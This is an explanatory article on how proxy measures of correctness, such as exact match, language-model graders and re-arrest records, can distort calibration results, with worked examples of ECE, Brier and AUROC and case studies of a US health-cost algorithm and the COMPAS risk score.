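# Proxy measures of correctness and the calibration results that rest on them

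## What a calibration study measures and where correctness comes from

A calibration study tests whether confidence matches accuracy. Confidence is how likely an answer or piece of work is to be correct, according to a probability that a model or person gives or a score that a researcher computes. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Weather forecasters, doctors and developers of language models care about calibration because people act on probabilities. A company might publish a chatbot's answers directly when confidence is above 90% and send the rest to a human reviewer. If the confidence overstates accuracy, more wrong answers will be published than the company expects.

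A calibration study needs a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Confidence scores are easy to get, since a researcher can ask the model for a number or compute one from its output probabilities. Judging correctness takes more work because someone has to check each answer. Many studies therefore use a proxy, which is any measure of correctness used in place of checking the answer against the truth.

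### Ten forecasts and a diagram

Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on ten days, with 60% confidence on five of them and 80% on the other five. Perfect calibration would mean rain on three of the first five days and four of the second five. If it rains on only two of the first five and three of the second five, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points at both levels. A calibration study needs far more than ten predictions, though, because even a forecaster whose 80% is exactly right will see rain on exactly four days out of five only 41% of the time.

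*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formal definition of calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1, the probability of a correct answer given confidence *p* is *p*. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

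A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers, an older network with five layers and a newer one with 110. The older network's points stayed close to the diagonal. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a few cases.

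### Four summary numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $n$ is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's mean confidence and its accuracy. Take 100 answers in three groups:

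| Group | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, which comes to 0.15.

That figure depends on the grouping. Merging the low and middle groups gives 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.48 and an accuracy of 0.46, and the ECE drops to 0.11, although no answer or confidence has changed. Opposite errors can cancel out within a single bin, as Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. ECE can also be low for a useless score. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the 5% that are wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language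 Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this problem in high-accuracy settings.

The signed gap is a simpler measure, equal to mean confidence minus overall accuracy. In the example it is 0.69 − 0.58, or +0.11, and the plus sign means overconfidence. Medical statisticians compare the same two averages under the name "mean calibration". The signed gap gives the direction of the error, which ECE does not. But underconfidence in one group cancels overconfidence in another, so the signed gap can be zero even when ECE is large.

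The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model minimises its expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its answer being correct.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that it ranks them no better than chance. If every answer in the table has its group's mean confidence, the AUROC is about 0.64.

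AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. A score can therefore rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

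*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that predict from a language model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. Probes trained on English kept a useful AUROC in other languages, but their ECE and Brier scores got worse.

### Where the verdict comes from

All four numbers are calculated from a mark of 1 or 0 for every answer. The signed gap and ECE use accuracy, which is the average of those marks. The Brier score uses each mark individually, and AUROC uses them to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. Regrading five of the wrong answers in the high group as correct lowers the ECE in the example from 0.15 to 0.10 without changing any confidence.

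*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) makes the substitution explicit by writing AUROC twice, once with the true marks and once with the marks that a correctness measure supplies. Published studies nearly always report the second version. Hanada and Futami show that collecting more answers generally does not remove the bias from faulty marks.

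For a rain forecast, the mark comes from a rain gauge and few people would argue with it. For an image classifier, it comes from comparing two category names. Free text is harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "the French capital" are all the same answer. These are the usual sources of the mark:

| Correctness measure | What the mark depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer's text is identical to a reference answer | Correct answers in other words |
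| Word overlap (such as ROUGE) | How many words or phrases the answer shares with the reference | Meaning, including a misplaced "not" |
| Embedding similarity | How close the answer and the reference are once a language model has turned both into lists of numbers | A wrong detail in a sentence on the right subject |
| Model grader | The verdict of a language model that receives the question, the answer and usually a reference | The grader's own mistakes and biases |
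| Answer key | Whether the answer agrees with the one the question's author recorded | Errors in the key |
| Software tests | Whether a program behaves as expected on the inputs the tests cover | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Recorded outcomes | What an institution wrote down, such as a diagnosis or a payment | Events that nobody recorded |

Word overlap and embedding similarity produce a score on a scale, so a researcher has to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. In the protocols that Santilli and colleagues collected, cut-offs ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, so the same answer can be marked correct in one study and wrong in another.

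This freedom can be abused. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) deliberately picked the correctness measure that made each of 14 confidence scores look best. One of these scores, perplexity, reflects the probability the model assigns to the answer's words. It ranked in the top three on 12.5% of their question-answering datasets under a reference measure that averaged several model graders, and on 44% under the hand-picked measures. They recommend adding tasks such as mathematics and code, where a fixed procedure can verify an answer without a cut-off.

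An answer key can be good evidence if someone has audited it. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues checked the answers to their 200 multiple-choice questions, confirming the mathematics by direct computation and the rest against primary sources. Such care is unusual. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive of computational linguistics. To measure correctness, 39% of the papers used model graders, 28% used word overlap, 21% used exact or near-exact match and 16% used embedding similarity. Some used more than one of these, and only 9% used human labels. Ilia and Aziz could not identify the correctness measure in seven papers. Of the 61 papers they counted as relying on automated marks, 14 compared those marks with human judgement.

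### Two different faults

A proxy can measure the right thing with errors, or it can measure a different thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of each. A ruler held at a slight angle still measures height, though inaccurately, and if its errors have no tendency in either direction, the average of many readings approaches the true value. Income, used as a proxy for socioeconomic status, measures a different thing. A payroll record can be exact and still leave out wealth, education and occupation.

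Social scientists describe these problems in terms of reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of repeated measurements. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "construct validity" to mean whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to language models used as graders. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) liken poor reliability to random scatter and poor validity to systematic bias.

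The analogy is useful, but it does not quite separate the two faults. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstated their height, men more so. Those errors are systematic, so averaging does not remove them, but the quantity being reported is still height.

The Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed for risk scores in child welfare and Guerdan and colleagues recommend, asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted its proxy perfectly. The same test can be applied to a measure of correctness by imagining that it runs without error and asking how its marks could still differ from correctness. This sets aside faults such as a software test that sometimes fails because a server is slow, which a faster server would fix. It leaves the faults that running the measure more carefully would not fix, such as a set of tests that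 never checks a program's security when "correct" was supposed to include "secure".

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) shows that calibration results can depend heavily on how correctness is defined. The models' unadjusted confidence was well calibrated only for exact match on code completion, where an output counts as correct if it reproduces the line a programmer wrote. Calibration was poor when correctness meant passing tests. The results can differ in this way even if both measures are applied without error, because reproducing a line is different from writing code that works.

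The two faults also need different remedies. If the proxy misjudges some answers, a researcher can check a sample carefully, estimate how often the proxy errs and adjust the result. If the proxy relies on the wrong definition of "correct", someone first has to decide what the word should mean, because careful checking against the wrong definition reproduces the problem.

### When a result is invalidated

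Almost any improvement in grading will change a calibration figure, but most of these changes do not matter. A result is invalidated, and not just inaccurate, when its sign, its ranking or the decision it supports changes under verified labels, which are carefully checked verdicts and the nearest available thing to the truth. This definition is close to the one in sensitivity analysis, where researchers work out how much label error a conclusion can withstand. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, for example, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found in two criminal justice datasets that even small label biases could call an analysis into question.

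The 100 answers in the earlier table show why the conclusion has to be specific, since they support a finding of overconfidence fairly well but a decision about publishing only weakly. Mean confidence was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.58, so the finding of overconfidence would reverse only if careful checking raised the number of correct answers by at least 12. Suppose, though, that a company will publish high-confidence answers without review if at least 75% of them are correct. By the proxy, 35 of the 50 high-confidence answers are correct, or 70%. If careful checking raised that number by three, the share would be 76% and the company would publish.

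Changing how correctness is measured can also change how confidence scores rank, but it doesn't always. Ilia and Aziz compared seven confidence scores on trivia questions, first with human marks and then with automated ones. For one small Llama model, automated measures of middling quality cut the AUROC of the score that was best under human marks by 0.10 on average, but its average rank was still 1.4. For a Qwen model, measures in the same quality band cut the best score's AUROC by 0.18, and its average rank fell to sixth out of seven. A reader relying on the automated measures would have picked the wrong method only for the Qwen model.

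Human grading is also imperfect, because graders sometimes disagree. Two people graded the same answers for Ilia and Aziz, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguously worded questions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

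## How grading errors change a calibration curve

A proxy can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The rates of these two errors determine how far the points in a reliability diagram move and in which direction.

### The equation for measured accuracy

Let *m* be the share of a model's answers at one confidence level that are truly correct. Suppose that, at every confidence level, the proxy accepts the same share *a* of wrong answers and the same share *b* of correct ones, so its false accept rate is *a* and its false reject rate is 1 − *b*.

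Correct answers make up a share *m* of the total. The proxy accepts *b* of them, which contributes *bm* to the measured accuracy. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − *m*, and the proxy accepts *a* of those, which contributes *a*(1 − *m*). Together:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = bm + a(1-m) = a + (b-a)\,m$$

Hanada and Futami use this equation at each confidence level. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derive the same equation for a model's overall accuracy.

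Measured accuracy plotted against true accuracy is a straight line that starts at *a* and ends at *b*. Its slope, *b* − *a*, is less than 1 unless the proxy makes no errors, so differences in accuracy look smaller than they are. The line crosses the diagonal where *m* equals *a*/(*a* + 1 − *b*). The proxy overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, whose line crosses the diagonal at a true accuracy of 75%.

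Now take a perfectly calibrated model and a proxy with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80. Out of 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The proxy accepts 720 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so it measures an accuracy of 73%. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Confidence minus measured accuracy |
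|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | +0.17 |

The model looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence. If the five groups are the same size, its measured ECE is 0.082, although its true ECE is zero. A model whose confidence really is too extreme produces the same pattern, so the diagram alone cannot show whether the model or the grading is at fault. A researcher who blamed the model might lower its 90% confidence to 73%, which would make a well-calibrated model underconfident by 17 percentage points.

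These error rates are realistic. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran several graders on answers to factual questions and had people look up the facts for 400 of them. A model grader that gave a yes-or-no verdict against reference answers had an average score of 0.03 on wrong answers and 0.80 on correct ones. (The equation also works for graders that give partial credit, with *a* and *b* as average scores.)

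### Errors that hide overconfidence

A lenient proxy can make an overconfident model look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a proxy accepts every correct answer (*b* = 1) and 40% of wrong ones (*a* = 0.40), and a model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 answers but gets only 500 right. The proxy accepts the 500 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. Measured accuracy is therefore 70%, which matches the model's confidence even though the model is overconfident by 20 points.

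The whole curve can be misleading in this way. With the same proxy, a model that is right 25% of the time at 55% confidence and 75% of the time at 85% confidence also falls on the diagonal. A truly calibrated model would look underconfident, with a measured accuracy of 82% at 70% confidence. ECE would therefore rank the overconfident model as better calibrated.

This mistake is probably harder to catch than the one in the first example, because a researcher who sees an unexpected gap may check the grading, but one who sees a curve on the diagonal has no such reason to.

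BEM, a small model trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent, comes close to these rates. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40 and correct answers an average of 0.85. If it graded a model with 70% confidence and 50% accuracy at those rates, the measured accuracy would be 62%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would appear to be 8 points instead of 20.

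False accepts can arise when the grader makes the same mistake as the model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 language models on the public HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. So *a* and *b* depend on both the grader and the model being graded, and rates measured on one model may not hold for another.

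### Why more data and more graders may not help

With more answers, measured accuracy converges on *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m* rather than the true accuracy. In the first example, a researcher with only 20 answers at 90% confidence would get a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 92% around the measured 73%, wide enough to include the true accuracy. With 10,000 answers, the interval would run from about 72% to 74%, and the researcher would appear to have strong evidence of overconfidence.

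Using several graders can reduce the bias, depending on how their errors are related. Suppose three graders each have *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.80 and err independently on any given answer. A majority vote accepts 2.8% of wrong answers and 89.6% of correct ones, which raises measured accuracy at 90% confidence from 73% to 81%. Five such graders would raise it to 85%, so some bias remains. Hanada and Futami show that the outcome of a vote follows the same kind of straight line as a single verdict, with new values of *a* and *b*.

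Averaging the three verdicts instead of voting leaves measured accuracy at 73%, because the graders all have the same error rates. Voting can make grading less accurate when the graders are very strict. If each accepts only 40% of correct answers, a majority of three accepts 35%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful for language models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and sampled the same model repeatedly to form a jury. For Qwen3 models on the LLMBar test, the correlation between errors in different votes was 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest model chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

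That model is a weak illustration, because a grader that is right less than half the time gains nothing from independent votes either. The results across all the single-model juries are better evidence. A formula that assumed independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of about 8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9 on a second test, PandaLM, while a formula that allowed for correlation missed by less than 1 point on both. Juries of different models also did worse than they would be expected to with independent votes.

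Feng and colleagues split each grading error into a fluctuation, which varies from run to run, and a systematic part, which stays the same. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the fluctuation, so agreement among graders is weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) warns that methods that estimate error from disagreement usually assume independent mistakes, and that they fail when models share errors.

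### Errors that change with confidence

So far *a* and *b* have been the same at every level of confidence. Hanada and Futami explicitly assume this, but the assumption can fail. A proxy error is confidence-dependent if its rate changes with the confidence of the answer, even among answers that are equally right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, half in tentative wording with 60% confidence and half in assertive wording with 80% confidence. Its accuracy is 50% in both groups, so its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. The grader accepts every correct answer, but assertive wording makes it more lenient towards wrong ones:

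| Wording | Confidence | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 60% | 500 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 60% |
| Assertive | 80% | 500 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 80% |

By the proxy, the model is perfectly calibrated. (Its AUROC also rises, from 0.50 to 0.62.)

No single pair of rates *a* and *b* can describe this grader. True accuracy is 50% in both groups, but measured accuracy is 60% in one and 80% in the other. With the same *a* and *b* for both groups, the equation would give them the same measured accuracy.

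Pooling the groups does not solve the problem. Across all 2,000 answers, the grader accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so a researcher who checked a random sample would estimate *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 1. From those rates, the researcher would calculate a true accuracy of 33% for the tentative answers and 67% for the assertive ones. The average, 50%, is right, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

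*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured how wording affects real graders. The researchers took 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which people had judged 844 correct, and added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" without changing the substance. Language models then graded each version against a reference answer. The last column below applies the equation to the resulting acceptance rates, using the true accuracy of 84%.

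| Grader | Wording | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Assertive | 17% | 91% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | Hedged | 11% | 74% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | Assertive | 38% | 90% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 13% | 48% | 42% |

With Llama-3-8B as the grader, the same answers would appear almost twice as accurate in assertive wording as in hedged wording. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted 87% of the correct answers in assertive wording and 89% in hedged wording. Both models accepted plain wording slightly more often than assertive wording, so acceptance did not rise steadily with confidence. People who graded a sample of 100 answers were 87% accurate on both assertive and hedged wording.

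Newer models seem less easily swayed by assertive wording. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had three models choose between hedged correct answers and assertive wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99% of the time, and the other two models 92% and 93%. Fabricated citations misled the models far more, cutting Claude's rate to 79% and the weakest model's to 51%.

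It is unclear how far this result applies to a grader that marks one answer at a time. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o was much steadier when it compared two answers. Its accuracy fell by only 3 points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was assertive. When it marked answers one at a time, hedging cut its acceptance of correct GPT-4 answers by 19 points.

Besides wording, shared misconceptions are another possible cause. If a wrong answer is a common misconception, a model may give it with high confidence and a grader may accept it for the same reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers only indirect support, because it measures overlap between graders rather than between a grader and the model it grades. Language models and a cheaper scoring model called the Decider scored the same work. On the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated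 its wrong verdict in 218 of 252 cases (86.5%), compared with the 47.9% expected from their general tendency to give those verdicts.

### A bound on the change in ECE

When error rates vary in unknown ways, readers can no longer use the equation to calculate how far a published figure is off. But grading errors can change binned ECE by no more than the disagreement rate, which is the share of all answers on which the proxy and the verified label differ.

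Grading errors can change a group's accuracy but not its mean confidence, because they change only the marks and leave the answers, their confidences and the groups the same. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) relies on this fact, and its adjustment for faulty labels needs only the average error in each group.

Write $c_k$ for the mean confidence of group *k*, $t_k$ for its accuracy under verified labels and $p_k$ for its accuracy under the proxy. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $c_k$ to $p_k$ and the distance from $c_k$ to $t_k$ cannot differ by more than the distance between $p_k$ and $t_k$:

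$$\Big|\,|c_k - p_k| - |c_k - t_k|\,\Big| \le |p_k - t_k|$$

Each false accept raises the proxy's accuracy for the group and each false reject lowers it. The difference $p_k - t_k$ is therefore the number of false accepts minus the number of false rejects, divided by the group's size $n_k$. Its absolute value cannot exceed the two numbers added together and divided by $n_k$, which is the group's disagreement rate $d_k$. Weighting each group by its share of the *n* answers and adding up gives:

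$$\left|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{proxy}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{verified}}\right| \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|p_k - t_k| \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, d_k \;=\; d$$

where *d* is the overall disagreement rate. The proof makes no assumption about why the proxy errs, so the bound covers confidence-dependent errors and mistakes that several graders share.

The lenient proxy in the second example reaches this limit. It disagreed with the truth on 200 of 1,000 answers and reduced the ECE from 0.20 to zero. In the first example, the disagreement rate across the five groups was 15%, but the ECE moved by only 0.082, in part because false accepts and false rejects partially cancelled within each group. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* about using a model's predictions of correctness to adjust confidence. Prediction errors that average out at a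 given confidence level don't harm the adjustment, however many there are.

The same limit applies to the Brier score. Changing the mark of an answer with confidence *c* changes its squared error by |2*c* − 1|, which is at most 1, so the average over all answers changes by at most *d*.

Some studies report a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. The triangle inequality also holds for this kind of distance, so the change is at most:

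$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(p_k - t_k)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, d_k^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, d_k} \;=\; \sqrt{d}$$

The last inequality holds because $d_k$ lies between 0 and 1, so $d_k^2 \le d_k$. This limit is much looser than the one on ECE. If the disagreement rate is 4%, ECE can move by up to 0.04, but the root-mean-square error can move by up to 0.20.

The limit is looser for root-mean-square calibration error because grading errors can change it more than they change the ECE. Suppose 4 answers out of 100 have 100% confidence and are all wrong, but the proxy marks them correct. Every other confidence group is perfectly calibrated and correctly graded. Both measures are then zero under the proxy, but under verified labels the ECE is 0.04 and the root-mean-square error is 0.20.

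### Applying the bound to a published result

The ECE under verified labels can differ from the published ECE by at most the disagreement rate, and it cannot fall below zero.

| Published ECE | Disagreement rate | Possible ECE under verified labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4% | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 0 to 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 4% | 0 to 0.07 |
| 0.03 | 20% | 0 to 0.23 |

A finding of poor calibration holds in the first row but might not in the second. A finding of good calibration is fairly safe in the third row but could be badly wrong in the fourth. Comparing two models requires more accurate grading because grading errors can change both ECEs. If one model has an ECE of 0.12 and another 0.18, their order is certain only if the two disagreement rates add up to less than 6%.

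A result that fails this test may still be right, because the bound describes the worst case. Feng and colleagues report a case in which a conclusion did reverse. They compared a model's stated confidence with adjusted versions of it, chosen for their low Brier scores under exact-match grading. On 141 answers that people had also graded, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The two sets of grades disagreed on 34% of the answers, so even an ECE of 0.30 under exact match could have been zero under the human labels.

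The adjusted confidence beat the stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score under exact-match grading, but was worse by 0.103 under human labels. Feng and colleagues show that wrongly rejecting an answer favours the method that gave it less confidence, in proportion to the difference in confidence. The change of 0.342 implies that the adjusted confidence in the 48 rejected answers was, on average, about 50 percentage points lower than the stated confidence. When the researchers repeated the study with new questions, the adjusted confidence was again worse under human labels, but only by 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero.

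The disagreement rate needs to be measured on answers like those in the study. The lenient proxy with *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 1 errs only on wrong answers, so it disagrees with the truth on 4% of answers from a 90% accurate model and on 20% from a 50% accurate model. A researcher who validated the proxy on the stronger model and quoted "96% agreement" in a study of the weaker one would give readers far too narrow a range.

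A low overall disagreement rate is also weak evidence that a decision about a small group of answers is sound. If the proxy disagrees with verified labels on 5% of all answers, and a fifth of all answers have confidence above 90%, the disagreements could all fall in that fifth and affect a quarter of it. In the earlier example, regrading three answers reversed the company's publishing decision but would lower the ECE only from 0.15 to 0.12.

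## Health costs for illness, and arrests for crimes

A score can match a recorded outcome well and still be badly calibrated to what its users care about, as happened in two American cases from the 2010s. Hospitals used an algorithm to find their sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Courts used scores to judge whether a defendant would commit another crime, but researchers tested those scores against new arrests.

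In both debates, "calibration" meant that Black and White people with the same score had the same outcome on average. Researchers did not compare a stated probability with a frequency.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a leading one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

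The study used risk scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next. Race was not among its inputs. At a given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker:

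| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Between Black and White patients with the same score, costs differed by 3% to 4% and the number of chronic conditions by 26%. The number of conditions is a count of recorded diagnoses, so it can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia also showed that the Black patients were less healthy.

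The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year with the number of chronic conditions held constant, and still $1,144 with the specific conditions held constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' bias.

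A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. The Oracle Test reveals this fault, because an algorithm that predicted every bill exactly would still have given equally ill patients unequal scores.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

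### Replacing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in what they predicted. This table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of risk:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
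| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target best, but none did badly on the others. The models differed only modestly in predictive accuracy, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

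Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

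The researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Checking for race among the inputs would not have caught the cost algorithm's bias, because that algorithm did not use race.

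### COMPAS and re-arrest

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom police did not re-arrest, a larger share of Black defendants than of White defendants had received a high-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

Critics replied that unequal error rates are not evidence of bias and that the right test is calibration. COMPAS passed that test, because Black and White defendants with the same score had similar re-arrest rates. Several researchers then proved that a score generally cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates if the groups' overall re-arrest rates differ. A calibrated score gives more high ratings to the group with more re-arrests, and some of those ratings go to people whom police never re-arrest.

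Much of this debate treated re-arrest as equivalent to reoffending, although public safety depends on crimes, whether or not they lead to an arrest. The share of crimes that lead to an arrest can differ by race. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

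The equation for measured accuracy shows what this does to a calibration test. If police never arrest an innocent person, the false accept rate is zero, and the re-arrest rate is the share of people who re-offend multiplied by the share of re-offenders whom police catch. Take two groups of defendants with the same score:

| Example | Group | Share who re-offend | Share of re-offenders whom police catch | Re-arrest rate |
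|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden miscalibration | A | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | B | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| False miscalibration | A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| | B | 50% | 60% | 30% |

In the first example, the score looks equally calibrated for both groups, but it overstates group A's risk relative to group B's. In the second, the score treats the groups correctly but appears to understate group A's risk. If police caught the same share of re-offenders in both groups, equal rates of re-offending would produce equal rates of re-arrest, and the comparison between groups would be sound, though the re-arrest rate would still understate how many people re-offend.

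### How many hidden re-offenders would change the result

Nobody has a verified record of every defendant's later crimes, so researchers cannot check COMPAS as Obermeyer and colleagues checked the health algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues instead calculated how many undetected re-offenders would overturn the finding of equal calibration. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that police made no false arrests and caught every Black re-offender, so that all the hidden re-offenders were White. They call these assumptions implausible and show how to relax the second. If some Black re-offenders also went undetected, the calculated number can be read as how many more hidden re-offenders there were among White defendants than among Black defendants.

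One common test of calibration uses a regression to check whether race still predicts re-arrest once the score is known. COMPAS passed this test. But if 4% of White defendants re-offended without being arrested, COMPAS could fail the same test for re-offending, depending on those defendants' scores. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores.

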